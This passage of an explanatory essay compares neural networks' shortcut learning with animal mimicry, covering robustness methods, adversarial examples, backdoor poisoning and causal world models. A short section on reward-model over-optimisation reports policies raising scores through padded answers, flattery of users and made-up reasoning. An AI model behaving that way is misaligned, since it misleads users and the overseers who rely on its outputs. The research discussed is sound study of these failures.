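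However, Burgert and colleagues found that the filter left about half the texture, while the fine shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape, so ResNet-50 might have done much worse if they had removed texture as thoroughly. The comparison between people and the network is more reliable, because both saw the same altered pictures.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that people often disagreed about which texture the original conflict pictures contained. When CNNs could choose any ImageNet class, they named the shape in 4% of these pictures and the texture in 21%, so most of their answers matched neither. The ratio of shape to texture answers also doesn't show how well a network recognises either cue, since a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

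Kim and colleagues made new pictures that showed either shape or texture clearly, and measured how high each network ranked the right label. By this measure, texture accounted for 0.49 of ResNet-50's use of the two cues, compared with 0.77 on the older test. The result may not hold for all of ImageNet, because they chose classes that are easy to recognise by one cue or the other. Still, the claim that ordinary CNNs mostly ignore shape now looks too strong. The older ones do still depend heavily on small details, which people can more easily do without.

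### Giving the worst group more weight

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a rare group has little influence on it. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss of the worst group instead. Sagawa and colleagues' version gives each group a weight and repeats these steps:

1. Take some training examples from a group and compute the network's loss on them.
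2. Multiply the group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a small positive number, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Adjust the network to reduce the loss on those examples, by an amount proportional to the group's weight.

Suppose four groups have equal weights, three have a loss of 0.1, the fourth has a loss of 2, and η is 0.5. After one update for each group, the fourth group's weight rises from 0.25 to 0.46 and each of the other weights falls to 0.18. If the network then improves on the fourth group, another group may have the highest loss and start to gain weight.

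This didn't reliably work on its own. Once a large network has memorised its training set, every group has a loss close to zero, so weighting the groups differently makes little difference. On the celebrity photographs, group DRO had the same worst-group accuracy as ordinary training, 41.1%. Sagawa and colleagues therefore made memorisation harder, either by stopping training early or by adding a strong penalty for large network weights.

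The penalty raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 76.9% to 84.6% with group DRO, but lowered it from 60.0% to 21.3% with ordinary training. Under ordinary training, a network that can no longer memorise the exceptions can get them wrong with little effect on the loss, because there are so few of them. Preventing memorisation therefore helps only if the loss also gives the exceptions enough weight.

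A simpler method is to show the network pictures from every group equally often, which researchers call upweighting. Sagawa and colleagues tuned all three methods and compared their worst-group accuracy, with the average in brackets:

| Training method | Waterbirds | Hair colour | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.7% (97.0%) | 47.8% (94.9%) | 66.4% (82.8%) |
| Upweighting | 88.0% (95.1%) | 83.3% (92.9%) | 64.8% (81.2%) |
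| Group DRO | 91.4% (93.5%) | 88.9% (92.9%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |

These improvements are large, though average accuracy fell by one to four points. Upweighting failed on the sentence pairs, apparently because it emphasized the rarest group too much and the others too little. Group DRO avoids this by changing the weights as the losses change.

Both methods need somebody to identify the shortcut and label every training example with its group. The labels don't have to be perfect. In one test on the celebrity photographs, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with one for whether the person was wearing lipstick, and added four irrelevant features such as glasses. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for the correct groups and 37.8% for ordinary training. But lipstick is a good guide to gender in these photographs, and there would have been no reason to choose it if nobody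 had suspected that gender was the shortcut.

### Retraining the last layer

A network's last layer computes a weighted sum of the features that earlier layers extract. If those earlier layers have already learned to recognise birds as well as water, changing the last layer's weights may be enough to correct the shortcut. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) proposes this remedy, called deep feature reweighting.

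Engineers train the whole network in the usual way, then freeze every layer except the last. They retrain the last layer on a small dataset in which all the groups are equally common. Half the waterbirds in this dataset are on land, so water no longer predicts the answer. If the last layer added up one perfect bird feature and one perfect water feature, the best weight for the water feature would be zero.

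The method also needs group labels, but only for the small set. If there are four groups, the rarest must have enough examples to fill a quarter of that set.

Features in real networks may not be as cleanly separated. If one feature responds to a long neck above a flat blue surface, the last layer can't keep the neck and discard the surface. This may partly explain the mixed results in Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, which examined last-layer retraining on medical and other data. They found that it can improve worst-group accuracy but that the retrained network remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

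### Adversarial training

Adversarial training protects networks against small changes that somebody has designed to deceive them. For each training picture, the training program searches for the small change that raises the loss most, and then adjusts the network to get the altered picture right. In the notation of the first section, it minimises

(1/N) · Σᵢ max ℓ( f(xᵢ + δ; θ), yᵢ ), with the size of δ at most ε

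where δ is the change to the pixels and ε is a limit that the engineers choose in advance. They don't need group labels or a suspected shortcut, but they do need to decide which changes count as small.

Replacing a lake with a forest changes an image far more than adversarial training usually allows for, so there is little reason to expect it to fix the Waterbirds problem. It also doesn't seem to change how networks use shape and texture. Kim and colleagues tested 12 versions of ResNet-50 with different amounts of adversarial training and found no significant shift in preference between the two cues, nor any increase in how well the networks used either. On the older conflict pictures, the same networks appeared to shift strongly towards shape. A network can therefore become more robust to one kind of deception without using more cues.

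### Broader data

Engineers can also change the training data so that the shortcut stops working. Geirhos and colleagues did this by repainting every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting. The shapes mostly survived, but the textures no longer predicted the label. ResNet-50 trained on these pictures classified by shape rather than texture 81% of the time, up from 22%. It was also more accurate under almost every kind of distortion tested, apart from blurring, although none of them had appeared in its training.

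But the repainting removed useful information along with the shortcut. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both kinds of picture, and then briefly on the ordinary ones alone, raised it to 76.7%. Texture caused problems when the network relied on little else, but it was useful as one cue among several.

Repainting images requires no group labels, but Geirhos and colleagues had to know that texture was the feature to randomise. The network could still have used the background, because a repainted lake keeps its outline.

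### Fixing one shortcut at a time

Real data often contain several shortcuts. In UrbanCars, another collection of composite pictures, the task is to tell city cars from country cars, and the two shortcuts are the background and an extra object. According to *Inference Dynamics* (2026), each shortcut matches the type of car in 95% of the training pictures, independently of the other. Both therefore match in 90.25% of the pictures, and both point to the wrong type in 0.25%.

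*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), which introduced UrbanCars, reported that reducing a network's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on another. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation based on a network that only adds up its features.

In Alavi's theory, a feature that is right with probability u has a salience of ln(u / (1 − u)), and the features are independent once the label is known. The core feature, here the car itself, adds its salience to a total. Each shortcut adds its salience if it matches the label and subtracts it if it doesn't. The network is right when the total is above zero. If engineers edit the training pictures so that a shortcut becomes random, that shortcut drops out of the total.

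Suppose the car itself points to the right answer 90% of the time, which gives it a salience of 2.20, while the background and the object each do so 95% of the time, which gives each a salience of 2.94. The table shows the total for pictures in which the car itself points to the right answer.

| Test pictures | No edits | Background randomised | Both randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background and object match | 8.09 | 5.14 | 2.20 |
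| Only the background misleads | 2.20 | 5.14 | 2.20 |
| Only the object misleads | 2.20 | −0.75 | 2.20 |
| Both mislead | −3.69 | −0.75 | 2.20 |

Before any edits, the network is wrong only when both shortcuts mislead it. After the engineers fix the background, it is also wrong when only the object is misleading. The network gives the object the same weight as before, but a matching background no longer cancels out a misleading object. So the gap in accuracy between pictures with matching and misleading objects can widen even if the network doesn't rely more on the object.

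Reliance can also literally increase. If the more noticeable cue in the earlier example of overshadowing had been random, the less noticeable one would eventually have had all the influence instead of 20%. This happens when two cues are redundant, whereas Alavi's theory assumes that each shortcut carries information of its own. To tell which explanation applies to a real network, researchers would need to measure how much its answers change when they alter the object, not just its accuracy in each group.

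Alavi proves that, in this theory, fixing another shortcut never reduces worst-group accuracy, although it can make particular groups worse. In the table, the lowest total rises from −3.69 to −0.75 and then to 2.20. Fixing every shortcut isn't always necessary. If the car itself predicted the label correctly 98% of the time, its salience would be 3.89, and randomising the background alone would be enough.

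The evidence agrees with the theory when the theory's assumptions hold. When Alavi trained simple networks of this kind on simulated data, 98.4% of the predicted declines occurred. But when only half the training examples were edited, as might happen in practice, only 35% did. Alavi also found the predicted pattern in deep networks trained on pictures of cats and dogs with four artificial shortcuts and on composite photographs of birds with two. These results support the claim that fixing one shortcut can worsen performance on some groups. They give less support to the pessimistic conclusion that people might draw from the whack-a-mole comparison, that fixing shortcuts achieves nothing.

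Editing the pictures can also introduce wrong labels, because the program that replaces the background may turn the city car into a country car. If the car itself indicates the correct label 98% of the time and one shortcut with 95% accuracy remains, then by Alavi's formula the network will fail in some groups once more than about 3% of the edits have this fault. If no shortcut remains, the threshold is almost 50%. In a simulation where every other example was perfectly consistent, a single bad edit among 1,000 examples eventually reduced worst-group accuracy to zero, because the network could fit that example only by ignoring the core feature.

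Alavi's method looks for shortcuts by examining the network's mistakes, then edits the suspected features. When it could choose from a library of the exact edits that the test designers had used, it did better on Waterbirds and UrbanCars than methods that need group labels. When other AI systems generated the edits, it did worse than with the exact edits but still beat ordinary training on five of six tests. The library is a considerable advantage because it already includes the right features to change.

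Removing shortcuts requires some information from outside the training data. As Alavi notes, two different causal structures can produce identical training data but differ in which feature will remain reliable. Each remedy supplies that missing information through group labels, a balanced set, a limit on changes or a choice of edits.

### More cues or more shortcuts?

Some newer image networks seem to use a wider range of cues. When the pictures were finely shuffled, the older ResNet-50 kept 28% of its original accuracy, a ResNet-50 with modern training kept 62%, and a newer network called ConvNeXtV2 kept 65%. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same structure, so the difference between them must come from training. Burgert and colleagues suggest that longer training and more varied alterations of the pictures were responsible. Several other recent networks, including some versions of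 EfficientNet and MobileNet, still depended strongly on local shape.

Kim and colleagues compared 32 versions of ResNet-50 and found that the more accurate ones tended to make better use of both shape and texture. Training that blended pictures or hid parts of them improved the use of both. They found the same relationship in OpenCLIP and DINOv2, two families of networks with much broader training. OpenCLIP was trained on about two billion captioned pictures, and DINOv2 on 142 million unlabeled ones. Both families relied more on shape than on texture. These are correlations, and Kim and colleagues measured accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, where a spurious feature can be as useful as any other.

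Making a network bigger is different from broadening its training. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) tested whether networks rely on a few spatial frequencies, which are patterns of light and dark at a particular scale. The researchers filtered pictures to keep only the frequencies a search had picked out for each class. The table shows the share of pictures from two of the ten classes that networks of three sizes recognised before and after filtering.

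| Network | Airliners, full picture | Airliners, filtered | Hummingbirds, full picture | Hummingbirds, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 layers | 96% | 100% | 62% | 78% |
| 34 layers | 96% | 100% | 64% | 90% |
| 50 layers | 96% | 98% | 60% | 86% |

All three networks, including the largest, recognised these classes more often after filtering removed part of the image. This suggests that a few frequencies were enough to trigger the answer. The figures don't include false alarms, so they don't show how often the same frequencies would make a network mislabel other images as hummingbirds. For most of the other classes, filtering made recognition much worse.

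The evidence for language models is less direct. Li and colleagues say that scaling up has not solved the problem, and cite a 2024 study that found large language models still exploit shortcuts in particular datasets. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of how language models pick up a task from examples in a prompt, lists how several shortcuts interact as a question for future research. BERT's failures on HANS are too old to show how a current model would do, and a current model that succeeded on HANS might still use other shortcuts.

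More data doesn't necessarily contain fewer shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues argued in their 2020 review that even very large and varied collections contain systematic biases. One network they describe labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. Adding a million photographs of sheep on hillsides would strengthen that association, while adding a few thousand of sheep in car parks would weaken it. Even then, the network may still rely on the hillside just because it fills more of the picture, an effect Hermann and colleagues found with backgrounds.

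On this evidence, broader training has brought image networks closer to robust tracking without removing their shortcuts. This is possible because a network can learn good and spurious cues at the same time. Nobody knows whether the total number of shortcuts has grown, since researchers can count only the ones they have thought to test.

As with birds that check eggs, the number of cues a network uses is a poor guide to how hard it is to fool. A network that recognises waterbirds by water, reeds and a flat horizon can still recognise them when fog hides one of these cues. But all three cues come from the background, so they will all mislead the network when a duck walks into a wood.

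## Is a spurious feature the same thing as a mimicked cue?

A network that misclassifies a duck in a wood and a bird misled by a cuckoo chick's rapid calling fail in the same way. Each keeps following a cue that no longer indicates what matters, which is whether the bird is a waterbird in the first case and how much food the nest needs in the second. The failures differ in origin, because the chick's calling evolved through its effect on the birds that feed it, while nobody has deceived the network.

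A cue can appear without what it usually signals. A *Photuris* firefly imitates the reply flash of a female *Photinus*, and a network mistakes the empty green hillside from the previous section for a herd of sheep. The reverse also happens. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that fail to recognise a cow on a beach, where there is no grass. This failure resembles camouflage rather than mimicry, since a bird misses a camouflaged moth when the usual signs of a moth are absent.

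### Who breaks the link?

Hoverflies came to look like wasps because birds ate fewer of those that did, so the resemblance exists because it fools birds. A network can also fail to recognize a cow on a beach, but the network's mistake isn't why the cow is there.

This is a difference between accident and optimisation, and both happen to animals and to networks:

| Receiver | The link breaks by accident | Something optimises against the receiver |
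|---|---|---|
| Animal | A cockroach runs from a swinging magazine | A reed warbler feeds a cuckoo |
| Network | A network misses a cow on a beach | An attacker alters a picture until the network gets it wrong |

The difference matters because a rare mistake may do little harm when nobody is looking for it and a great deal when somebody is. Suppose a detector is wrong about one picture in 10,000. Somebody who shows it 100 ordinary pictures has about a 1% chance of seeing it fail. Somebody who can try 50,000 pictures has a 99% chance of finding one that fools it, and can then use that picture repeatedly. Natural selection is a similar kind of search, over mutations instead of pictures.

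An attacker can also create the link. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* compares shortcuts with backdoor attacks, in which somebody adds a few pictures to the training set that all have the same small coloured patch and the same false label, such as "horse". The trained network works normally on pictures without the patch, but labels any picture with the patch "horse", whatever it shows. Lotem's imaginary host has a similar problem when it learns what its chicks look like from a nest that contains only a cuckoo chick.

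### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, usually very slightly, to make a network give the wrong answer. In a well-known case, researchers changed a photograph of a panda in a way people could not see, and a network that had labelled it correctly then labelled it a gibbon.

Such small changes can work because a network adds up a great many inputs. Take a simple network that multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. An attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.01. If the attacker raises every pixel that has a positive weight and lowers every pixel that has a negative one, the score rises by

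10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1

If the changes were the same size but went up or down at random, most would cancel out, and the score would typically move by about 0.01. The deliberate change moves the score a hundred times as far, which helps explain why ordinary graininess in a photograph so rarely has this result. Real networks aren't this simple, but an attacker can find the right direction for each pixel with the calculation engineers use in training, applied to the picture instead of the weights.

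### Over-optimising a reward model

Training can optimise a system against a detector even when there is no attacker. To make a language model more helpful, engineers often ask people which of two answers is better, then train a second network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers people prefer. They then adjust the language model's policy, the probability it assigns to each possible answer, so that its answers score higher. Here the reward model is the receiver, and its score stands in for what people would want.

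Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, summarise a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues, who used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people to measure the true quality of every answer. They trained a second reward model on the gold model's preferences and optimised a policy against this second model. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score rose at first, then stalled or fell.

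The usual measure of how far a policy has moved is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, K. If the new policy always gave an answer that the old one gave once in a thousand times, K would be the natural logarithm of 1,000, or about 6.9. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score initially rose in proportion to the square root of K. Aouad and colleagues add the effect of the amount of preference data. In their mathematical model, the average improvement can't exceed

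σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

where σ is how much the answers vary in quality, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to any one question. If p is 1%, the most that a policy can gain is about 2.5σ with 1,000 comparisons and 4.5σ with a million. Moving the policy further can't raise this limit, because the comparisons contain no more information about which answers are good. The formula doesn't say that quality must fall beyond that point, only that it stops rising.

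When Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with up to 300,000 comparisons, its general form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. But they too used a large reward model instead of people, so the evidence about human preferences is indirect. The problem seems to be general. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that it also appears in methods that don't train a separate reward model, and that policies raise their scores by giving longer answers, agreeing with the user and making up reasoning.

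A padded answer is quite like the cuckoo's calling, since both compensate for something missing by exaggerating a feature that the receiver rewards. Nobody intended either one; training strengthened whatever raised the score, just as selection strengthened whatever brought more food. In this respect, over-optimisation is closer to mimicry than a deliberate attack on an image network is.

A spurious feature is therefore not yet a mimicked cue. The grass behind the cows was there before anybody trained a network. It would become the equivalent of a mimicked cue if somebody started adding grass to pictures to get the answer "cow".

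### What makes the response a mistake?

A frog will snap at almost any small dark thing that moves past it, including a thrown pellet. Philosophers disagree about whether the frog has made a mistake when it snaps at the pellet. It may have wrongly taken the pellet for food, or it may have correctly detected something small, dark and moving that happened not to be edible.

Teleosemantics, a family of theories, answers such questions by looking at evolutionary function. Artiga's *Signaling without Cooperation* explains the best-known version, Millikan's, in which a sender produces a signal or an internal state and a receiver acts on it. The sender and receiver can be two animals or two parts of one animal. The signal represents whatever has to be present to explain how the receiver's response succeeded in the past. For example, the white-browed scrubwren, a small Australian bird, gives a trill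 that makes other scrubwrens flee. Fleeing helped their ancestors only when a predator was coming, so the trill means roughly "predator approaching".

By the same reasoning, snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when they snapped at food, so a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake. Other philosophers, such as Karen Neander, hold that the sender alone determines the content. On that view, it is natural to say that the frog's visual system represents something small, dark and moving, in which case it was right about the pellet. The frog gets no food on either view, and the disagreement is only about whether it misrepresented anything.

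Mimics are a problem for Millikan's version because it requires sender and receiver to have evolved as partners, each benefiting at least partly from the other. When a *Photuris* female lures a *Photinus* male with his own species' flash, the flash seems to mean "female willing to mate", even though she evolved to eat him and he gains nothing from answering her.

Artiga offers several solutions and does not choose between them. The simplest is that the predator's flash means nothing and the male wrongly takes it for a signal. Male bees make a similar mistake when they try to mate with a clump of blister beetle larvae that looks and smells like a female bee. Alternatively, the predator's flash might inherit its meaning from the flash it copies, since if *Photinus* females began to flash differently, selection would tend to change the predator's flash to match. Artiga's most radical suggestion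 is that the light-producing mechanisms of the two species count as a single biological kind, which on the whole cooperates with the males.

The simplest answer, that any error is in the receiver's response, also suits networks best. Nobody sends the grass behind a cow as a signal, so the grass has no meaning to get wrong. The comparison between mimics and spurious features requires only that the receiver's response can be wrong.

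A network usually counts as wrong when its output isn't what its designers wanted. One could try to base the standard on the network's training history instead, because training keeps changes that lowered the loss, much as natural selection keeps traits that helped animals survive. By Millikan's reasoning, the internal state that produces the answer "waterbird" would be about waterbirds, because it lowered the loss when the label was "waterbird". The network would then be wrong about the duck in the wood by that standard. A philosopher who looks only at what triggers the state could reply that the state is about water, and that the network's answer is correct because there isn't any.

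So the dispute about the frog also arises for networks, and the training history may not settle it. In the star-and-moon example, shape and location fitted the training set equally well. But unlike the frog, a network has designers, and people can at least ask them which of the two they meant.

### Are adversarial features real?

The designers' standard may miss patterns that people can't see but that do go with the right answer, and a network that falls for an adversarial example may have been following one of them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue for this view in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They code the two possible labels y as +1 and −1 and treat a feature as a number f(x) computed from the picture x. A feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero when an attacker makes the worst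 small change to every picture. Suppose an attacker can shift any feature by 0.5. A feature with an average of 0.8 falls to 0.3 and is still useful. One with an average of 0.3 falls to −0.2, so it now points to the wrong label on average. Ilyas and colleagues call features like the second one non-robust.

To find out whether networks can learn from non-robust features alone, researchers took ordinary photographs, chose a wrong label for each, and altered the picture slightly until a trained network gave that label. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled a cat. They trained new networks on the altered pictures with the wrong labels, then tested those networks on ordinary photographs with the right labels. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and a simplified version of ImageNet.

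| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Originals with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with wrong labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with wrong labels on a fixed scheme | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most striking because, under the fixed scheme, all the pictures from one class got the same wrong label, so a network that relied on anything visible in them would have learned the wrong answer. If it relied only on dogs' ears, for example, it would have called every ordinary dog a cat. The new networks must have used something in the alterations that also occurs in ordinary photographs.

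The alterations came from a network trained on correct labels, so some of what it had learned leaked into the new training set. This does not undermine the result. The alterations were too small to change what people could see, so most of the leaked information must have been about non-robust features, which the experiment was designed to test.

A more serious reply is that a predictive pattern may be an artefact rather than a property of the things in the picture. An artefact is a regular pattern that arises from the way an instrument processes what it receives. For example, the pitch of a train's horn seems to drop as the train passes, although the horn hasn't changed. The drop will mislead someone who doesn't understand it, but it isn't noise, because someone who does can use it to work out the train's speed. If non-robust features are like this, they could be predictive and still be a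 poor guide in new conditions until researchers understand where they come from.

One way to look for artefacts is to check which patterns several different instruments all pick up. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) did something similar in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They made one set of pictures with only robust features and another with only non-robust ones, then trained networks on each set in four ways. One method used labels, as usual. The other three used no labels and trained networks to match altered copies of the same picture, fill in hidden parts, or remove noise. The researchers then tested how well a simple classifier could identify objects from what each network had learned.

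On CIFAR-10, each training method kept at least 79% of its accuracy on ordinary pictures when networks were trained on robust features instead. With non-robust features, the worst method kept 31%. Both sets of features came from networks trained with labels, so their origin alone can't explain the difference. The researchers conclude that non-robust features are more like shortcuts, useful under one training method but not very useful under the others. They also found that adversarial examples made for one method rarely worked on another.

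This weakens the claim that networks have found deep regularities that people miss, but it doesn't refute the original experiment, which concerned only training with labels. Ilyas and colleagues also acknowledged that some adversarial examples don't depend on useful features.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, start from the idea that a network can store more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The features then overlap, so activating one slightly activates others. This interference is normally small, but an attacker can activate many overlapping features at once so that the effects add up, as with the 10,000 pixels. In small artificial networks that squeezed 100 features into 20 dimensions, more superposition generally made attacks more effective, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In a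 real image network, they could show only that adversarial training seemed to reduce superposition, because nobody has a way to change superposition directly.

The two explanations may be compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, so it has fewer features to store and they overlap less, but it describes the origin of adversarial examples as an open question. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) likewise presents interference as a complement to the account by Ilyas and colleagues.

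The answer affects what adversarial examples should be compared with. If non-robust features really belong to cats, an attacker who adds them to an image of a dog is copying a mark of cats that people can't see, much as a cuckoo's egg might match its host's in ultraviolet light. If the features are artefacts, the attack is more like the oystercatcher's giant egg, which works because of how the bird responds to an egg outside the normal range.

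### Does the receiver adapt?

Mimicry limits itself to some extent, because a cue that mimics use too often stops being worth following. Suppose that for a male firefly, being eaten is as bad as losing four matings. He does better to fly towards answering flashes as long as fewer than one in five come from predators. Above that, selection would favour males that ignored the flashes or checked something else, and the predators' mimicry would work less often.

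A network with fixed weights has no such protection, because its answers don't depend on how common adversarial pictures are. An attack that works can keep working on every picture it applies to until engineers notice and retrain the network.

Some animals are stuck in the same way, though. The philosopher Fred Dretske imagined predators with an inborn aversion to brightly coloured poisonous frogs, isolated where the only bright frogs were harmless mimics. They would go on avoiding good food, at least until selection changed them. A predator that had learned to avoid bright colours would usually unlearn it once the colours stopped predicting anything unpleasant. A deployed network is like the predator with the inborn aversion, but without the selection that might eventually correct it.

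Engineers can supply the missing adaptation, for example through adversarial training, which amounts to an arms race inside the laboratory. When they optimise a policy against a fixed reward model, only the policy changes, so it has time to find the reward model's errors. Engineers can counter this by collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model, or by limiting how far the policy may move from its starting point.

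A host bird has no equivalent of that limit, since it can't halt the evolution of cuckoos at a certain point. But relaxing the limit takes many more comparisons, because the useful value of K in the formula above grows only with the logarithm of their number. If each answer is relevant to 1% of questions, roughly doubling the K that 100,000 comparisons can support would take 100 million comparisons.

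### What carries over from animals to networks?

Success under ordinary conditions doesn't show which cue a receiver uses, or whether it would cope without that cue. This is the safest inference because it depends only on the structure that all the cases share. Ganson, in *A role for representations in inflexible behavior*, proposes a test for animals much like an out-of-distribution test. It changes what a cue indicates without changing the animal, for instance by altering the proportion of bright frogs that are poisonous. The predators would behave as before, but more or fewer of their refusals would be correct. If their success depends on the proportion, they were relying on the colour for information about poison. The Waterbirds tests similarly changed what the backgrounds indicated.

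In egg recognition, a receiver's safety depends on which cues a deceiver can copy. That lesson applies to a neural network only where something is optimising against it. An engineer worried about attackers should ask what they can change and how easily, while one worried about the network failing to recognise cows on beaches should ask which features are likely to change together when the network moves to a new place. A defence against one problem may not help with the other, as adversarial training and the Waterbirds pictures suggested.

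Cuckoo hosts acquired extra cues over many generations of selection. A network gets the equivalent of that selection only if engineers keep training it on its failures, so we shouldn't expect networks to acquire extra cues just because the hosts did.

A network's reliance on one cue also doesn't suggest that the cue is good enough. When an animal has used a single cue for a very long time, that is some evidence, though not proof, that its mistakes do little harm or that a better detector's drawbacks would outweigh its benefits. Natural selection has acted on cockroaches' needless runs and missed toads, but a network trained only on cows in fields has never been penalized for missing a cow on a beach.

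## Does robustness require a model of the world?

If engineers penalised a network for missing a cow on a beach, in a car park, in a snowfield and in every other possible setting, memorising a few extra backgrounds would no longer help. The network might have to learn how cues are connected to the things they indicate, so that it could work out which cues a given change would make unreliable. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a version of this claim in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, showing that a system that decides well under a large enough class of changes must have learned what causes what in its environment. A robust system would then have a world model, an internal model of how its environment behaves that can predict the effects of changes in it.

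### A doctor changes wards

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who sorts patients by risk and moves to a ward where the patients have already had some treatment. In a version with invented numbers, 30% of the patients on the old ward have an infection, and 80% of the infected patients and 10% of the others have a fever. The doctor has to flag the infected patients. A missed infection counts as a loss of 4 and a false alarm as a loss of 1, so it is best to flag anyone whose chance of infection is above 20%. On the old ward, 77% of patients with a fever and 9% of patients without one are infected, so the best rule is to flag only the patients with a fever.

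A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Here the arrow runs from infection to fever. An intervention changes a variable from outside, regardless of its usual causes. If the nurses on the new ward give everybody a drug that suppresses fever, they intervene on fever, but 30% of the patients are still infected. The doctor can no longer tell which ones, and should flag everyone.

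The old ward's records don't show whether infection causes fever or fever causes infection. The percentages would be the same either way, but the drug's effect would differ.

| | Infection causes fever | Fever causes infection |
|---|---|---|
| Infected on the old ward | 30% | 30% |
| Infected after the fever drug | 30% | 9% |
| Best decision after the drug | Flag everyone | Flag nobody |

Regret is how much worse a system does on average than the best policy available to it, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions based on observations. A doctor who kept flagging only patients with a fever would flag nobody on the new ward and lose 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 per patient. The best policy, flagging everyone, would lose 0.7, so the regret is 0.5.

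The share of a hospital's patients who have the infection can also change. If only 2% of them have it, a patient with a fever has a 14% chance of being infected, and the doctor should flag nobody. A doctor who knew the causal graph could work this out in advance, because infection still produces fever at the same rate.

### What does the theorem assume?

Richens and Everitt consider what they call local interventions, which change a variable by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the other variables. The rule might set the variable to one value, shift it by a constant or swap yes and no. The class also includes mixtures, which apply one intervention with some probability and another otherwise, and changes that hide some of what the system observes.

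The theorem assumes that each variable has a finite number of possible values and that the variables include all common causes of one another, though the system needn't observe them all. It also assumes that no single policy is best under every distribution, since a system with such a policy would not need to adapt. Finally, it assumes that the system is told which change has occurred. This makes the result more general, because any knowledge required to adapt to known changes is also required to adapt to unknown ones.

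If a system has the best policy for every change in the class, an observer can use those policies, together with knowledge of how good each outcome is, to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities for everything that influences the outcome. The exceptions require very finely tuned environments, such as one where a variable affects how much the outcome varies but never its average.

Real systems aren't perfect, so a second theorem allows some regret. It requires that, for every change σ in the class,

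E[U under the system's policy] ≥ E[U under the best policy] − δ

where U is the value of the outcome and δ is the most regret allowed. The observer can then recover an approximate causal model. Its errors are zero when δ is zero and grow in proportion to δ while δ is small, and it may leave out some weak causal links. A third theorem runs the other way and shows that an accurate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

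### Reading a causal model off decisions

The proof relies on the points at which the system's decision switches. Suppose an observer wants to find the share u of patients who are infected after the fever drug, without examining any of them. She asks what the doctor would do on a mixed ward, where a fraction q of the patients come from the drug ward and the rest are not infected. Nobody there has a fever, so the doctor has to flag everyone or no one, and flagging is better when q × u is above 0.2. If the doctor switches at q = 2/3, then u must be 0.3. If the doctor flags nobody even when q is 1, then u is at most 0.2, and the observer can find it by mixing in infected patients instead.

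She then asks the same question about a ward where every patient has had something that causes a fever. If u is again 0.3, fever has no effect on infection.

To find the fever rates, the observer varies the share of patients who are infected. The doctor starts flagging patients with a fever once about 3% of the ward is infected, and those without a fever at about 53%. If a is the fever rate among infected patients and b is the rate among the others, the first switch implies that a/b = 8, and the second that (1 − a)/(1 − b) = 2/9. Only a = 0.8 and b = 0.1 satisfy both. The observer has now worked out the whole causal model only from seeing when the doctor flags people.

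The more regret the doctor may have, the less precisely the observer can estimate u. If the regret can be as high as 0.05, the switch on the first mixed ward may come a little early or late, and the estimate can be anywhere from 0.286 to 0.316. If the regret can be as high as 0.1, the range is 0.273 to 0.333, about twice as wide.

In larger graphs, the method works backwards from the outcome. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* explains that the system has to take account of the outcome's direct causes, then the causes of those causes, and so on. Richens and Everitt also tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden yes-or-no variables, and showed that it could recover the underlying causal model from simulated agents' choices.

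### A world model that only labels

The theorem doesn't cover tasks in which the decision affects the outcome by changing the environment, which excludes most robot control. Classification is a standard example of a task it does cover, because calling a picture "waterbird" doesn't change the bird. Richens and Everitt expected that they could drop this restriction, and Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, have since proved a version for systems whose actions affect their environment.

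So a system that only attaches labels could meet the theorem's conditions and have a causal model of everything relevant to its task. Such a model is a real gain over having more cues because, by the third theorem, it would be enough to make good decisions about any other objective that depends on the same variables. In Sterelny's terms, it could support a wide response breadth. But a labelling system may have no other objectives and no means of acting on them, so it remains open whether having such a model makes it an agent. Slides on the theorem by Causal Incentives (2024) list as one of its consequences that it is reasonable to ascribe intent to robust agents. The theorem alone doesn't establish this, since it applies equally to classifiers.

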